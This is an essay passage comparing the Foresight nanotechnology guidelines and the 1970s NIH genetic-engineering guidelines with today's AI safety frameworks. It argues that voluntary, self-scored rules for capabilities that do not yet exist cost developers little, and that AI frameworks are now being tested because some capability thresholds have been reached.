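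Like AI safety frameworks, the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) set conditions for a capability that nobody yet had. This had an advantage, since nobody had a product to protect while the rules were being written. But for the same reason, companies gave up nothing by accepting them. The guidelines had companies score their own compliance from 0 to 5, so a company with no replicators could have given itself a 5 for controlling them. Even so, Jacobstein admitted that the discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines hard for people to accept.

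The drafters took encouragement from the guidelines on genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories continued to submit their experiments for review voluntarily. But those laboratories were already doing the experiments, and NIH could withhold money from the many others that depended on its grants. Foresight had no working technology and no grants to withhold.

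Nobody built the molecular machines that the guidelines covered, so we don't know whether developers would have followed the guidelines. We therefore can't credit the guidelines with preventing grey goo or say that they failed. The drafters also hoped that the guidelines would become the basis for enforceable law, but legislators never had to consider such a law. The practical problem turned out to be ordinary particles that might be toxic. By 2006 Jacobstein was distinguishing these from molecular machines, and he expected regulators to deal with the particles by extending existing health and safety rules.

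AI developers are not in the same position, because some of the abilities they set thresholds for have arrived. OpenAI began treating a system as High in biology in 2025 and confirmed in 2026 that a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. From then on, following its framework required money and time, and the company's decisions became evidence of how far it would keep its promises.
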